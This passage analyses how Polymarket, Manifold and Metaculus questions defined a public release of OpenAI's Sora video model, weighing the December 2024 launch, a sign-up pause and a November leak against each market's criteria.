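Polymarket's contract on a 2024 release, which Struct reproduces, required Sora to be "launched and publicly accessible" by the end of the year. An open beta or a waitlist that anyone could join qualified, but a closed beta or other private launch did not. OpenAI's own statements were the main evidence for settling the contract, along with a consensus of credible reporting.

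Manifold's *What will be announced during OpenAI's "12 days of Shipmas?"* (2024) let people bet on several possible announcements, including "Sora available to use". Its creator defined this as being available to "some members of the public, not just to private alpha testers", though not necessarily to all free users.

The strictest definition of a public release comes from a Manifold market about a different kind of product, *Will OpenAI release an image model better than DALL-E 3 in 2024?* Its creator required that a new OpenAI customer with a credit card be able to use the model immediately. OpenAI could charge for it, limit how much each person used it and offer it in only one country. But OpenAI could not use a waitlist or require people to have used its other products first, which the creator considered much the same as a closed beta.

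| | Polymarket contract | Manifold "Shipmas" market | Manifold image-model market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid subscribers only | Not mentioned | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unavailable in much of Europe | Not mentioned | Allowed, since some of the public had access | Allowed |
| New sign-ups paused | Probably no obstacle | No obstacle | Could matter |
| Launch of 9 December | Met | Met at once | Met while sign-ups were open |
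| Leak of 26 November | Not met | Definition arguably met, but not an OpenAI announcement | Not met |

The launch met the "Shipmas" definition as soon as ordinary subscribers began making videos. Willison was one of them, and his first prompt asked for a pelican riding a bicycle along a coastal path. The later pause didn't change this, because some members of the public already had access. The market's creator had written, with a crossed-fingers emoji, that there would surely be "no controversy" about any of the resolutions. The Sora option resolved YES while people were still betting on others, such as GPT-5.

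Polymarket's wording left slightly more room for argument. The contract required availability to "the general public" but did not mention price or country, so a trader holding NO shares could have objected that Sora was closed to free users and most Europeans. But the contract also accepted an open waitlist, even though someone who joined in December might still have no access at the end of the year. It would be strange to accept a waitlist and reject a product that thousands of strangers could buy and some were already using. Accrue lists the contract as resolved at 100%, meaning YES.

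The pause in sign-ups is a more serious problem under the image-model criteria, because a new customer who arrived during it could have paid for Plus and still been unable to make a video. If the criteria required access only at some point in 2024, the first hours were enough, assuming new customers could sign up then. If they required lasting access, the answer depends on when sign-ups reopened, which is unknown.

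The better argument for YES is that the rule against gatekeeping was aimed at products reserved for existing customers, and the pause did not favour them. A subscriber of two years who had no Sora account was shut out just like someone who had joined that day. A weaker argument is that the pause was a kind of rate limit, which the creator allowed. A rate limit normally restricts how much a user can do, whereas the pause kept people out altogether.

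That market resolved NO on 1 January 2025, but its page gives no reason, so the NO may not have been a ruling on Sora's release. The new model also had to make better images than DALL-E 3 across a broad range of prompts. The creator had decided that a video model could qualify only if practically every frame was better, to stop people from picking out the best one. Sora could easily have failed that test while meeting the requirement for release.

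### The best argument for NO

EMARKETER wrote that Sora had "finally launched to the public" and, in the next sentence, that most of the public still couldn't access it. Both statements were reasonable, because "the public" can mean either people OpenAI had not chosen or people in general. On the evening of 9 December, Sora's users were a closed group, much like the testers of the research preview.

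OpenAI had picked the testers, whereas the December users had got in by buying a subscription and arriving early. OpenAI had also announced that the research preview was over and described the pause as temporary. The term defined in most of these markets is a closed test, and a service that stops admitting new users because it is full has still opened to the public. For a market only on whether OpenAI would "release" Sora "to the public", YES was the more natural reading, and choosing it would have been well within the discretion that Manifold allows creators.

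Sora Turbo counted even though it was a new version and OpenAI never sold the model it previewed in February. OpenAI called the new version Sora, and none of the three sets of criteria required the February version.

The only clear disagreement about terms that survives from launch week on Manifold was about Sora's price. On 10 December, the day after the launch, the creator of the price market indicated that it would probably resolve to $25, because a $20 Plus subscription appeared to provide about ten minutes of video. Three days later it resolved to $125. A trader who had bet Ṁ350 on $125 argued that the description required the longest possible clips, which only Pro subscribers could make. Thirty 20-second clips at 720p would use 16,200 credits, which would cost $324 at Pro's rate of 10,000 credits for $200. The nearest available answer was $125. Traders who had relied on the creator's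 rough first reading lost.

### Why the November leak did not count

For about three hours on 26 November, anyone who found the artists' page could make a Sora video without paying or joining a waitlist. In that narrow sense, the page was more open than the December launch.

The leak still did not meet Polymarket's criteria, because OpenAI had not launched anything. Its spokesperson told Goldman that day that Sora remained in a research preview, and OpenAI's statements were the contract's main source of evidence. The leak did not meet the image-model criteria either, because they required OpenAI to market the product itself. Even a release by a partner such as Microsoft would not have qualified.

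The "Shipmas" definition is less clear on this point. Taken alone, "available to some members of the public" would have let the leak by a few angry testers trigger a YES, since visitors with no connection to the test programme were making videos. But the market was about what OpenAI would announce during a series of livestreams that began nine days after the leak.

The title of Manifold's yes/no market had a similar safeguard because it specified a release by OpenAI. The Washington Times (2024) described the access OpenAI gave selected reviewers before December as a "limited release", so without the words "to the public" in the title, people might have argued for YES months earlier.

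### The question Metaculus left open

Metaculus still had its question about Sora's release date open in 2025. The question was due to close on 29 December and resolve on 1 January 2026. The available copies of the page do not include the resolution criteria or explain why the question was still open.

The forecast's movement does not fit well with simple neglect, though neglect is possible. In the earlier copy, with 15 forecasters, Metaculus gave a 10% chance that the release would come after 30 December 2025. In the later copy, with 21 forecasters, that chance was at least 50%, because the median had passed that date. Some people had probably entered new forecasts after the launch, and anyone who thought the launch qualified should have chosen December 2024.

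Metaculus's criteria may have required free access, wider availability or something else that OpenAI did not offer. Forecasters may also have seen that the question was still open and concluded, without any ruling from Metaculus, that the launch had not counted. With so few participants, a few such forecasts could have moved the median a long way. If the criteria did exclude the launch, that would not make Manifold's YES wrong, since the two questions may have required different levels of access.

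### What happened to Sora afterwards

OpenAI later widened access to Sora, but capacity remained a problem. In spring 2025, after the earlier pause at launch, it again paused video generation for new users because a popular ChatGPT image feature was overloading its servers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI disables Sora video generation as user surge overwhelms servers*. Access continued for existing users, who by then included the Team and Enterprise subscribers OpenAI had left out in December.

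On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, which could generate speech and sound effects along with video. It came with a social app for iPhones that let users put themselves and their friends into clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) stated that the version from the previous December, now called Sora 1 Turbo, would remain available.

The new app would have fit the image-model criteria less well than the 2024 launch did. It was free at first, but people in the United States and Canada needed an invitation, and the creator of that market had ruled out this kind of restriction. The app would probably have qualified under Polymarket's wording, because anyone who had it could sign up to be notified when their access opened, which is close to an open waitlist.

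The market's question was whether OpenAI would release Sora by the end of 2024, regardless of how long the product lasted. Neither the release of Sora 2 after 2024 nor OpenAI's withdrawal of the Sora product on 26 April 2026, more than 16 months after it went on sale, makes the December launch a test.
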